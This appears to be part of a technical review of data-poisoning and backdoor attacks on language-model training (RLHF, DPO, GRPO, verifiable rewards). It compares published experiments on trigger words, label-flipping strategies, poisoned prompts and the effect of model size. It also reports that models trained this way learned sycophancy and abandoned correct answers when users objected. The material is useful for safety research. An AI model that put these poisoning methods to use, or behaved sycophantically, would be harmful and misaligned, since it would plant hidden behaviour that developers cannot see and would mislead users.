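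The disagreement most likely comes from the starting policies. Anthropic's preferred answers include few thoughtful refusals, and some are only the less harmful of two bad replies. A model fine-tuned on them, as in 2023, probably gives harmful answers fairly often, and PPO can reinforce those answers. Sanderson and colleagues included thousands of explicit refusals in their SFT data, and their models complied with almost no harmful requests unless that data was poisoned. With the figures in the invented example, this difference alone could determine whether the policy produces enough harmful answers for PPO to reinforce.

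The tests also differed. In 2023 the test prompts came from the same Anthropic dataset as the PPO prompts. Sanderson and colleagues trained on those conversations but tested on blunt instructions held out from their SFT refusal data, such as a request for a guide to identity theft. Their SFT stage had taught the models to refuse this kind of request. A poisoned reward model might have changed the policy's answers to Anthropic-style conversations but not to these instructions, and the test would not have detected that change.

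The drift penalty may also have contributed. Sanderson and colleagues set β at 0.3. If harmful answers start at 0.1%, the formula above requires a score gap of about 2.1 to make them as common as safe ones, which corresponds to a reward model that assigns an 89% probability to annotators preferring the harmful answer. The gap of 2.1 is only a rough guide, because the scale of rewards and penalties varies between implementations. A reward model trained on Anthropic's noisy comparisons may not often produce a gap that large. In one of the paper's examples of a flipped comparison, the user asks for help ambushing Joe Biden. One answer is a confused question and the other remarks that this is serious. Neither helps with the ambush, so flipping the label teaches the reward model little about harm. During PPO, Sanderson and colleagues also used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights.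 This could have made new behaviour harder to learn, although they raised the learning rate to compensate.

A later experiment supports the emphasis on starting behaviour. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) largely followed the 2023 pipeline, including poisoned SFT data, and tested PPO on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Only violent requests were poisoned, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. With 1% poison, far below the 5% threshold from 2023, adding "SUDO" to violent requests produced harmful answers about 62% of the time on both models. But these models also gave harmful answers to 23–24% of normal inputs. If that rate held for triggered prompts at the start of PPO, 425 of them would yield about 100 harmful answers to reward. In the example of a well-behaved model, five times as many prompts yielded only 2.

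The trigger probably accounts for less than these figures suggest. Dutta and colleagues also tested the models trained on "SUDO" with violent requests followed by angry sentences that were not used in the poisoning. Gemma-2B still gave harmful answers 42% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B 44%. With "SUDO", the rates were around 20 percentage points higher. The narrow topic may also have helped the attack, since the 2023 attack on murder prompts needed a poisoning rate of only 3%.

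DPO was also only slightly easier to poison than PPO here. With 1% poison and the "SUDO" trigger, Gemma-2B's attack success rate was 67.5% after DPO and 62.5% after PPO. If PPO is harder to poison mainly because the policy has to find harmful answers itself, the difference should shrink when the policy already writes such answers very often. The difference was very large in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, where the starting models almost always refused.

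### Attacks with easier goals

Some attackers want behaviour that every policy already shows to some degree. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model write longer answers, which would raise costs because AI companies commonly charge by the token (a word or part of a word). They used the same open-source training code as Rando and Tramèr, with LLaMA-7B as the base model. Their SFT data was clean, and they flipped the preference labels on 5% of a separate set of harmlessness comparisons without changing the prompts or answers.

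Their method, RankPoison, picks the comparisons to flip in three steps. It starts with pairs in which the rejected answer is longer. It then keeps those whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, so that flipping them does little damage to safety. Finally, it flips the pairs with the biggest difference in length. This requires access to the whole dataset, which an ordinary annotator wouldn't have.

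After PPO, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73.10% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. When randomly chosen pairs from the first step were flipped instead, the model gave longer answers on 57.09% of prompts. RankPoison also hid the attack better than random flipping did. A separate classifier judged 9.90% of the RankPoison model's answers harmful, compared with 13.65% after random flipping and 7.41% for the clean model.

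A small change in the reward model was enough to make the policy's answers 36% longer. The clean reward model gave the longer of two test answers the higher score in 41.52% of pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.17%, a shift from a mild preference for short answers to no overall preference. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, a reward model that preferred the harmful answer in about 70% of triggered pairs did not change the policy. Any set of sampled answers contains longer and shorter ones, so PPO can act on even a small change in how the reward model scores length.

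Wang and colleagues also planted a backdoor triggered by questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one on 70.15% of those questions, but also on 54.37% of prompts without the trigger, where average answer length grew by about 14%. The reward model had separated the two cases much better. Poisoning raised the share of pairs in which it scored the longer answer higher from 32.89% to 64.82% with the trigger, but only from 43.55% to 44.32% without it. A policy can therefore respond to a trigger less selectively than its reward model does, which would make a backdoor easier to notice.

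*Best-of-Venom*, by Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), describes an attack meant to make a model mention a chosen company or group, favourably or unfavourably, for commercial or political ends. They tested 24 attacks without a trigger, combining six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, with both sentiments and two datasets. The policy had 11 billion parameters and the reward model 3 billion.

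Their attacker writes new answers as well as labels. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs (1%) to a dataset of 349,000 comparisons from Reddit, and 2,000 poisoned answers (5.1%) to the SFT data. For Anthropic's helpfulness data, the shares were 4.6% of the comparisons and 2.3% of the SFT data. They trained the policy with best-of-N instead of PPO. The policy writes 32 answers to each prompt, then trains to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. They repeated this three times.

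Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions became more common from round to round and reached at least 10% of top-ranked answers. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks that aimed for favourable mentions, those mentions reached at least 95%, so the model praised the target in answer to almost anything. Such a model would be useless to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. In five of the six failures, the desired mentions stayed at 3% or less.

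Attacks succeeded whenever the model, after SFT, mentioned the target with the right sentiment in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, if the 32 answers to each prompt were independent, the reward model would have at least one suitable answer to choose on about 82% of prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, it would have one on only 3%. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model also preferred the poisoned answer to the honest favourite at least 82.8% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model would probably succeed only with targets that the clean policy already mentions often enough. They inferred these thresholds from attacks that poisoned both stages, so the exact figures may not hold when only the reward model is poisoned.

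They also approximated an attack on the SFT data alone by letting a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policy's answers. The reward model picked few answers that mentioned the target until most of the available answers did. Sanderson and colleagues found something similar when they combined poisoned SFT data with clean comparisons. As a defence, Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest drawing SFT data and comparisons from different sources.

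### Is the goal the reason they succeed?

The most informative comparison is between Wang and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues. Both used clean SFT data, poisoned 5% of the comparisons and trained with PPO, but only Wang and colleagues' attack, which aimed to lengthen answers, changed the policy. A policy's answers routinely vary in length, whereas the refusal-trained models almost never complied with harmful requests. Longer answers also don't conflict with the simultaneous safety training, which is partly why Wang and colleagues chose that goal.

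An attack without a trigger has a further advantage, because the poisoned reward model favours the target behaviour on every prompt. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's responses rose from 1.70% to 76.31%. This is consistent with the exploration argument, even though the behaviour was rare in the clean model. With 42,500 prompts, a policy that used exclamation marks in 1.7% of its answers would produce over 700 answers in which they could be reinforced, while a trigger on 5% of those prompts would leave about 36. Adding an exclamation mark also changes very little of an answer, so it adds little to the drift penalty.

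The poisoned SFT data and the 32 attempts at each prompt also helped the attack in *Best-of-Venom*, so its goal alone doesn't explain its success with 1% of the comparisons. An easy goal doesn't guarantee success either, as the six failures show. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant than favourable ones, even though Baumgärtner and colleagues used the same amount of poison for both. On Anthropic's data, this may be because honest annotators dislike unfavourable mentions. A clean reward model preferred the response with the unfavourable mention to the originally preferred response in 13.9% of pairs, compared with 30.5% for a favourable mention. That explanation doesn't fit the Reddit data, where the clean reward model slightly favoured the unfavourable mentions.

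The 2023 comparison at 3% poison comes closest to a controlled test of how the attacker's goal affects the difficulty of an attack. With the same training method, the attack was easier when the backdoor had the narrower goal of eliciting content about murder. The low poisoning rates in *RLHFPoison* and *Best-of-Venom* are therefore good evidence that annotators can bias a model's style or opinions, but they don't show that a universal jailbreak backdoor would need less than 5% poison.

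## Whether the threat carries over to newer training methods

Rando and Tramèr poisoned comparisons that people had made, then trained their policies with PPO. Developers of open models have since replaced both the human comparisons and PPO. A test on a state-of-the-art model would therefore have to use newer training methods as well as a larger model.

### How developers train newer models

The best evidence comes from fully open models, whose developers publish the training data as well as the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a reasoning model trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. None of these stages relied on people choosing between two answers.

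SFT used about 2.3 million examples, with answers mostly written by other language models. For DPO, the team assembled 200,000 comparisons in which a strong model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every preferred answer and a much weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. This method, called delta learning, needs no annotator because the label depends only on which model wrote the answer. It assumes that a consistent gap in quality matters more than the quality of either answer. Training the Olmo model to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but training it to prefer such answers over weaker ones improved it.

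The last stage used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Some rewards came from automatic checks (verifiable rewards) and others from a language model acting as a judge. The team used a version of GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers the previous generation, reports that switching to GRPO removed the need for a reward model when training the 32B version with verifiable rewards.

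Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the Olmo 3 model without extended reasoning used a more varied set of comparisons. Delta learning supplied 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced another 125,000 by judging answers from 23 open models, and the remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

People still write many of the prompts. About 41,000 of the 200,000 DPO prompts for the reasoning model came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. A stranger could have contributed prompts to such a collection without being able to label answers.

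The risk is harder to estimate for companies that keep their training data private because, as Lambert points out, outsiders don't know their mix of human and AI labels. To estimate how much one dishonest annotator could corrupt, an outsider would also need to know how many comparisons each annotator supplies and whether the annotators' prompts are reused in policy training. The Olmo reports show that developers can train a capable model without human comparisons, but they aren't evidence that the largest companies have stopped using them.

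### How a flipped label enters DPO

For one comparison, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Training on a flipped comparison therefore changes the policy itself, with no reward model in between.

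The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training step, shows why the attacker doesn't have to wait for the policy to find a harmful answer. Writing r̂ for the score just described, it is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term gives the direction that makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the factor in front scales the update. At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so every score is zero and the factor is β/2 for every comparison, whether its label is honest or flipped. This holds even if the starting model would produce the harmful answer only once in a million attempts.

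DPO has a weakness for an attacker because its loss compares only two particular answers. Suppose that with the trigger present, the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain refusal as a certain set of burglary instructions (invented figures). With β at 0.1, raising the policy's implied preference for the instructions to 90% means multiplying their odds against that refusal by about 3.5 billion, which would make them millions of times as likely as the refusal. But training could achieve most of this change by making that one refusal extremely rare, and the policy could still refuse in other words.

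*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses label flips mathematically. "Offline" means that training uses a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance, as DPO normally does. The proofs cover log-linear policies, which are simplified models in which a fixed list of numbers, called features, describes each answer. In these models, the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt.

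Let Δψ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and m the current gap between their DPO scores. An honest label contributes −βσ(−m)Δψ to the gradient, and a flipped one contributes βσ(m)Δψ. The difference between them is

$$\beta\,[\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m)]\,\Delta\psi = \beta\,\Delta\psi$$

because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1. The gap m has disappeared, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount at every point in training. An attacker who knows the features can calculate the effect of each possible flip in advance, then look for a set of flips that add up to the change they want.

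The paper also derives a minimum number of flips. It assumes that each answer's feature list has length at most 1, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. If G is the length of the honest data's gradient at the model the attacker wants, the attack needs at least G/(2β) flips. With β at 0.1 and G at 100, the minimum is 500 flips. A lower β reduces the effect of each flip, but it also reduces the effect of the honest comparisons that contribute to G, so the bound doesn't imply that a low β protects the model.

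Real language models are not log-linear. For more general models, the shift caused by a flip has an exact formula but usually changes during training, so the attacker can't rely on a calculation made beforehand. The analysis also assumes that the attacker sees the whole dataset, whereas a dishonest annotator sees only their own work. Even deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is computationally hard in general. A similar result holds for simple linear reward models, so the constant shift is not unique to DPO.

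### How much poisoned data DPO needs

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reported that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough for DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on the Anthropic harmlessness comparisons that Rando and Tramèr had used in 2023, and used the same attack, adding a trigger to the end of the prompt and flipping the label.

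They tried several ways of choosing which comparisons to flip. In the most effective, they trained a clean copy of the target model with DPO, ranked all the comparisons by how strongly this copy favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one, and flipped those at the top. To measure harm, they had GPT-4 rate answers to 200 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model as a second check. The table gives GPT-4's average ratings for Llama 2 with the trigger, where higher means more harmful.

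| Poisoning share | Random flips, 2 epochs | Selected flips, 2 epochs | Random flips, 5 epochs | Selected flips, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five epochs, selected flips at 0.5% did about as much damage as random flips at 4%. After two epochs, the selected flips had little effect. Random flips at 0.5% or 1% did almost nothing at either point.

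A crowdworker would struggle to reproduce the 0.5% result, because choosing which comparisons to flip requires the complete dataset and a cleanly trained copy of the target model. Choosing them with a different model may not work. The comparisons that ranked highest for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared only 22% of their top 0.5%. An annotator who flips whatever comparisons they are given is closer to the random case, where a clear effect appeared at about 4%.

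The comparison with PPO is also loose. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr, who trained most of their policies for one epoch and planted a backdoor with 3% poison when they trained for two. Comparing five epochs of DPO with one of PPO may exaggerate DPO's vulnerability. Choosing which comparisons to poison does seem to matter more for DPO, since Rando and Tramèr gained little from flipping those with the largest reward gaps. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO is more robust to efficient attacks because it learns the reward and trains the policy in separate steps.

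Sanderson and colleagues provide better evidence for a difference, because they ran both methods in one study and found DPO much easier to poison. The gap seems to be largest in models that refuse reliably before preference training, as a developer would want.

Attacks without a trigger required much more poisoned data. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without adding a trigger, they had to flip 25% of them to match the effect of flipping 50% at random, even when they selected which ones to flip.

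Learning the attacker's preference doesn't always change what the model writes. The DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* was meant to make a model express negative views about AI whenever a prompt concerned AI, so the topic itself was the trigger. In each poisoned comparison, the preferred answer criticized AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the criticism. The researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons and trained for one epoch.

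On new prompts about AI, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 30% on Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% on Qwen2.5-7B. Yet both models had learned the poisoned comparisons almost perfectly. The share of these comparisons in which the model gave the attacker's preferred answer the higher probability rose from 6.5% before DPO to 98.7% afterwards for Pythia, and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. The researchers suggest that this gap may arise because the DPO loss is relative. A model can learn to rank one written answer above another and still write something different from both.

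This result doesn't contradict the successful jailbreak backdoors, because the attacks have different goals. A refusal and a compliant answer usually differ within the first few words, so a small change at the start can alter everything that follows. A critical remark about AI could appear anywhere in an answer or be left out. That might explain the gap between the results, but the experiment didn't test it, and the researchers ran each model only once. The two models also come from different families, so the lower rate on Qwen is weak evidence about the effect of size.

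### When AI models or users supply the judgements

Delta learning uses no individual judgements that an outsider could corrupt, so flipping a label would require tampering with the developer's own systems. The models that write the answers could still introduce problems, and Blank and colleagues found that they can pass on an unwanted trait by accident.

Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy as how often a model abandons a correct answer to a factual question after the user objects. They used 1,000 questions and 11 objections. DPO raised the rate in Olmo 3 7B from 12% to 32%, and later training with verifiable rewards left it roughly unchanged. The rate reached 35% when they trained only on the delta-learning comparisons, and fell to 0.6% when they reversed every label in that set.

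The cause was a difference in sycophancy between the two models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B, and every label favoured Qwen3 32B. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 more models using other pairs of answer-writing models. The logarithm of the ratio of each pair's sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

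Checking individual comparisons would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the full dataset were longer conversations, and a search found just 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed a model giving way to a mistaken user. Removing up to 60,000 comparisons that an attribution method had flagged made little difference. Ordinary SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of that increase came from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

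Nobody planted this behaviour, and it needed no trigger, but it suggests that a compromised answer-writing model could influence another model through comparisons that all look harmless. A backdoor tied to a secret word might not spread in the same way, because the answer-writing model could behave normally on every prompt in the dataset.

Using answers from many models appears to reduce this risk. The GPT-judged half of the Olmo data, which had answers from 23 models, produced less than half the increase in sycophancy. The earlier model Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic after DPO on comparisons that an AI judge had selected from the answers of a pool of models. Its sycophancy rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B.

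Using several models to write the answers does not protect against a compromised judge. One AI judge labelled 125,000 comparisons for Olmo 3, far more than a single crowdworker is likely to supply. If an attacker had given that judge a hidden preference for harmful answers when a trigger was present, it could have mislabelled every comparison that contained the trigger. The attacker would still need prompts with the trigger in the dataset, and at least one harmful answer for the judge to prefer.

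Ratings from ordinary users come closer to the threat that Rando and Tramèr described. A user can write the prompt and then approve or reject the answer, so one person controls both things the 2023 attack needed. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel and colleagues, 2025) is about using such feedback to insert unauthorized knowledge into a model that everyone shares. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of attacking reinforcement learning through rewards or prompts. Capping the number of ratings accepted from each account would limit what one attacker could do.

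### When an automatic check supplies the reward

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it essentially robust to poisoned preference data. With verifiable rewards, the policy generates several answers and a fixed rule scores them, so training uses no outside preference labels. This argument assumes that one trusted organization runs the training. Sanderson and colleagues note that other researchers have poisoned GRPO in a decentralized system, where untrusted computers generated some of the answers.

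Guo and colleagues left the automatic check unchanged and instead added 200 poisoned prompts to the training data. Each prompt combined a checkable task with a harmful request so that the policy tended to earn the reward when it complied and lose it when it refused. The check covered only the answer to the task, so harmful text elsewhere in the response did not reduce the reward.

The poisoned prompts made up about 2.4% of the mathematics data, 2% of the coding data and 1.5% of the science data. The table shows how often the models trained on mathematics gave harmful answers to triggered requests.

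| Model | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

The poison hardly affected normal behaviour. On harmful requests without the trigger, the poisoned models' safety scores were within 0.6 points of the cleanly trained models' scores. On general benchmarks, the 3B Qwen model scored 63.5% after poisoned training and 62.1% after clean training, so a developer watching those scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

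The attack depends on exploration, just as poisoning through PPO does. GRPO gives attempt i, with reward r_i, an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation (std) cover all attempts at the same prompt. Guo and colleagues used eight attempts. If one of them earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so training strongly reinforces whatever the successful one did. If all eight earn the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce.

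The untrained Qwen models already complied with 10% to 14% of triggered requests. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of complying, about 64% of prompts would produce at least one compliant answer in eight attempts. An answer also had to solve the task to earn the reward, so the choice of prompts mattered. When Guo and colleagues stopped checking whether candidate prompts could elicit a response that was both harmful and correct, the attack success rate on one test set fell from 59.0% to 9.3%.

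Both papers can therefore be right. Sanderson and colleagues claim only that an attacker can't corrupt preference labels if training doesn't use them. The attack by Guo and colleagues requires someone who can supply training prompts, and it exploits what the automatic check ignores. Verifiable rewards would stop a dishonest annotator whose only job is to rank answers, but they offer much less protection if the developer takes tasks from public datasets that anyone can upload or edit.

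Some of the measured harm comes from the trigger itself, which is a long set of instructions rather than a single word. On the JailbreakBench test set, adding the trigger to direct requests raised the attack success rate against the unpoisoned Qwen2.5 7B from 2% to 18%. The poisoned model reached 59%, so training accounts for most of the increase. A separate severity score rose less, from 8.8 to 30.5. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a long trigger is easier to detect.

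They also found that SFT was the easiest training method to poison and RLHF the hardest. In SFT, about 50 poisoned examples had the same effect as 200 in training with verifiable rewards. But the SFT backdoor spread less well to unfamiliar agent and coding tasks, where 200 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 38.9% after SFT and 81.9% after reinforcement learning. This agrees with Rando and Tramèr's suggestion that reinforcement learning spreads a backdoor beyond the attacker's examples, even though the reward here comes from a fixed rule.

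Longer reasoning gave no protection either. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on mathematics, the attack raised the success rate from 22.5% to 84.2%. The rate was 83.0% when the model reasoned for fewer than 500 tokens and 87.0% when it reasoned for more than 1,500. In the longest responses, the harmful content tended to come at the end, after a long stretch of legitimate work, so a filter that checks only the opening would miss it.

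## What a larger model changes

Rando and Tramèr called for tests on larger models but did not specify whether to increase the size of the reward model, the size of the policy, the model's abilities or the amount of data it learns from. Increasing one of these could help an attacker, while increasing another could hinder them.

### Four meanings of "larger"

A larger reward model may learn the trigger more easily. In the 2023 experiment, the 13B reward model reversed more of its rankings than the 7B one at 3% poison, which hints at this effect. The policy's size matters later in training, when the policy learns to produce harmful answers from the corrupted scores. In DPO, the same model learns the preferences and writes the answers, so we can't tell from an experiment with a bigger model which role made the difference.

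A newer model can also be more capable than an older one with the same number of parameters, usually because its developers used better data, trained it for longer and gave it more refusal training. Some attacks only work on capable models. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that hid harmful training examples in a cipher. GPT-4 learned the cipher and then gave harmful answers, but GPT-3.5 never learned it.

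More training data dilutes the poison with more honest examples. This may matter little in pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. But because model size and data grew together, the larger models' ability to learn from few examples could have offset the extra dilution. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), models' sensitivity to poison changed during training as well as with size, so two models of different sizes could differ in sensitivity only because one was further along in its training.

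### Why size might help or hinder an attacker

The argument that larger models are easier to poison starts from a 2020 finding by Kaplan and others, cited by Bowen and colleagues, that larger language models learn more from each example. A backdoor is a pattern that only a few examples contain, so a larger model should need fewer of those examples to learn it. Clean data won't slow that learning if the trigger rarely appears in it.

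Each step could fail. The 2020 finding is about average accuracy in predicting text, and a model could improve on average without getting better at detecting one odd word. And if the trigger is a common phrase, clean examples may contain it too and contradict the poisoned ones.

If the argument holds, larger models should learn a backdoor from a smaller share of poisoned data or after fewer passes through the data, whether the developer uses SFT, DPO or a separate reward model. The difference between model sizes should also appear only at intermediate amounts of poison, because no model learns the backdoor from very little and all of them learn it from enough.

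The opposing argument depends on how the model behaves before the attack. Developers usually give large commercial models thorough safety training, so these models seldom write harmful answers. A poisoned reward model therefore has almost nothing harmful to reinforce.

This argument predicts resistance under PPO but not under DPO or poisoned SFT, where the training data contains the harmful answers. It also predicts no protection for traits that safety training does not address, such as answer length. Its weakest step is the connection with size, because a developer can train a small model to refuse reliably and a large one to refuse rarely. For example, in the three Qwen models that Guo and colleagues poisoned, the rate of harmful answers did not fall steadily with size before the attack, although it did fall somewhat with size afterwards.

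Both arguments could be true of the same training run. A larger reward model might learn the trigger from fewer flipped labels, while a well-trained policy might still never write the answers that the reward model scored highly. Sanderson and colleagues' smallest model resisted their PPO attack, but this doesn't help to separate the two arguments, because its reward model was apparently just as small.

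### PoisonBench

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of models under preference poisoning in *POISONBENCH*. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on clean data and then training it with DPO on poisoned comparisons for one epoch.

Fu and colleagues carried out two kinds of attack, both triggered by the question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. One, content injection, is meant to make a model mention a chosen subject, here Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to work the subject into the preferred answer. In one poisoned comparison, an answer about travelling from New York to California includes a question about whether the user is driving a Tesla. They poisoned about 4,800 comparisons this way, 3% of Anthropic's full set of 160,800.

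The other attack, alignment deterioration, is meant to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions. It flips the labels on 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers separately on these four qualities. Fu and colleagues picked the 3,098 comparisons in which the two answers differed most on the quality under attack but were about equally good overall, so that the flipped labels would look reasonable.

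For content injection, they defined attack success (AS) and stealth (SS) as

$$\text{AS} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - |f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}|$$

Here f is the share of answers that mention the subject. The values of f with and without the trigger come from the poisoned model, and f_clean comes from a model trained the same way on data without the poison. If the clean model mentions Tesla in 0.1% of its answers and the poisoned model mentions it in 65% of its answers to prompts with the trigger, attack success is 64.9 percentage points. For alignment deterioration, a separate reward model scores the quality of the answers, and attack success is the drop from the clean model's average score to the poisoned model's score with the trigger.

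The table gives the average attack success over the four subjects or qualities for six model families that Fu and colleagues tested at more than one size.

| Family | Sizes | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 8.0, 29.2, 15.7, 31.0, 78.3, 54.0 | 16.3, 23.3, 27.4, 27.6, 30.9, 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B, 14B | 36.8, 81.9 | 24.5, 28.7 |
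| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B | 66.9, 12.0 | 20.2, 24.0 |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 9.7, 15.0 | 13.1, 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B, 9B | 10.6, 8.9 | 20.1, 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B, 9B | 2.3, 0.7 | 24.1, 26.9 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that a larger model is not inherently more resistant, and that the effect of size varies between families.

### Why the results don't form one trend

Content injection became more effective with size in two of these families and less effective in three. In Qwen-2.5, its effectiveness rose unevenly up to 14 billion parameters and then fell. The effect of size also varied widely by subject. From the 14B to the 32B Qwen-2.5 model, success with immigration fell from 79.9 to 18.5 points, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the fall in the average. From the smaller to the larger Llama-2 model, success with Trump fell from 95.9 to 2.1 points, while success with Tesla rose from 4.3 to 11.1.

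The low score of the 13B Llama-2 model looks more like a failed training run than an effect of size. Its stealth score was unusually poor, at 83.8% for Starbucks. Because the clean model had mentioned Starbucks in only 3 of 8,552 answers, the poisoned model must have mentioned it in about 16% of its answers to ordinary prompts, compared with about 25% when the trigger was present. So the model didn't simply resist the attack. It partly learned the attacker's behaviour but barely tied it to the trigger, and a more efficient learner should be better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Fu and colleagues don't report how much their scores would vary if they repeated the training, so there is no way to check this explanation.

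Models of similar size differed as much as models of very different sizes. Among the ten models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, content injection scores ranged from 0.7 to 66.9. Yi-1.5 9B had the lowest score, and even after five epochs its mentions of Tesla and Trump had risen by less than 10 percentage points. Neither its size nor too little training can explain this resistance.

The same group provides some evidence about more capable models of the same size. Content injection was less successful on the newer model in every comparison. Its success fell from 66.9 points on Llama-2 7B to 42.5 on Llama-3 8B and 18.4 on Llama-3.1 8B, from 52.0 on Qwen-2 7B to 31.0 on Qwen-2.5 7B, and slightly between the 14B versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. Alignment deterioration showed no consistent pattern across the same pairs, and Llama-3 8B lost more quality than Llama-2 7B. Model families change in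 many ways between generations, so the drop in content injection could be due to better data, longer training or something else.

The choice of trigger could matter more than model size. When Fu and colleagues replaced "What do you think?" with "SUDO", the attack's success in making Llama-3 8B mention Tesla rose from 5.6 to 96.6 points, and its success with Qwen-1.5 14B rose from 64.8 to 99.4. The larger model's score was more than ten times the smaller model's with the ordinary question, but almost equal to it with "SUDO". With "please" as the trigger, both scores were below 7 points and the smaller model had the higher one. The two models come from different families, so this isn't a clean test of size, but the results fit the prediction that differences appear only when an attack is neither too weak nor strong enough to work on every model. A low score in the table also shows resistance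 only to one ineffective trigger, and an attacker would choose a better one.

Alignment deterioration looks much more regular. The drop in quality was greater in the larger model of every pair, and it grew at every step in the Qwen-2.5 series. This is partly because larger models start from a higher level. Averaged over the four qualities, the clean Llama-2 models scored 60.0 at 7B and 63.6 at 13B. Subtracting the drops leaves 39.8 and 39.6 with the trigger, so the poisoned models scored almost the same. The two Yi-1.5 models also scored about the same with the trigger, and in the OLMo, Gemma-2 and Qwen-1.5 pairs the larger model still gave better answers.

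This would be expected if the poison taught every model to write answers about as poor as the ones the flipped labels favoured, because a better model starts from a higher score and so loses more. Attack success on this measure would then rise with size even if larger models were no easier to poison. The higher starting point may not explain everything, though, since the drop as a percentage of the clean score is still a little greater in the larger model of each pair (38% against 34% for Llama-2).

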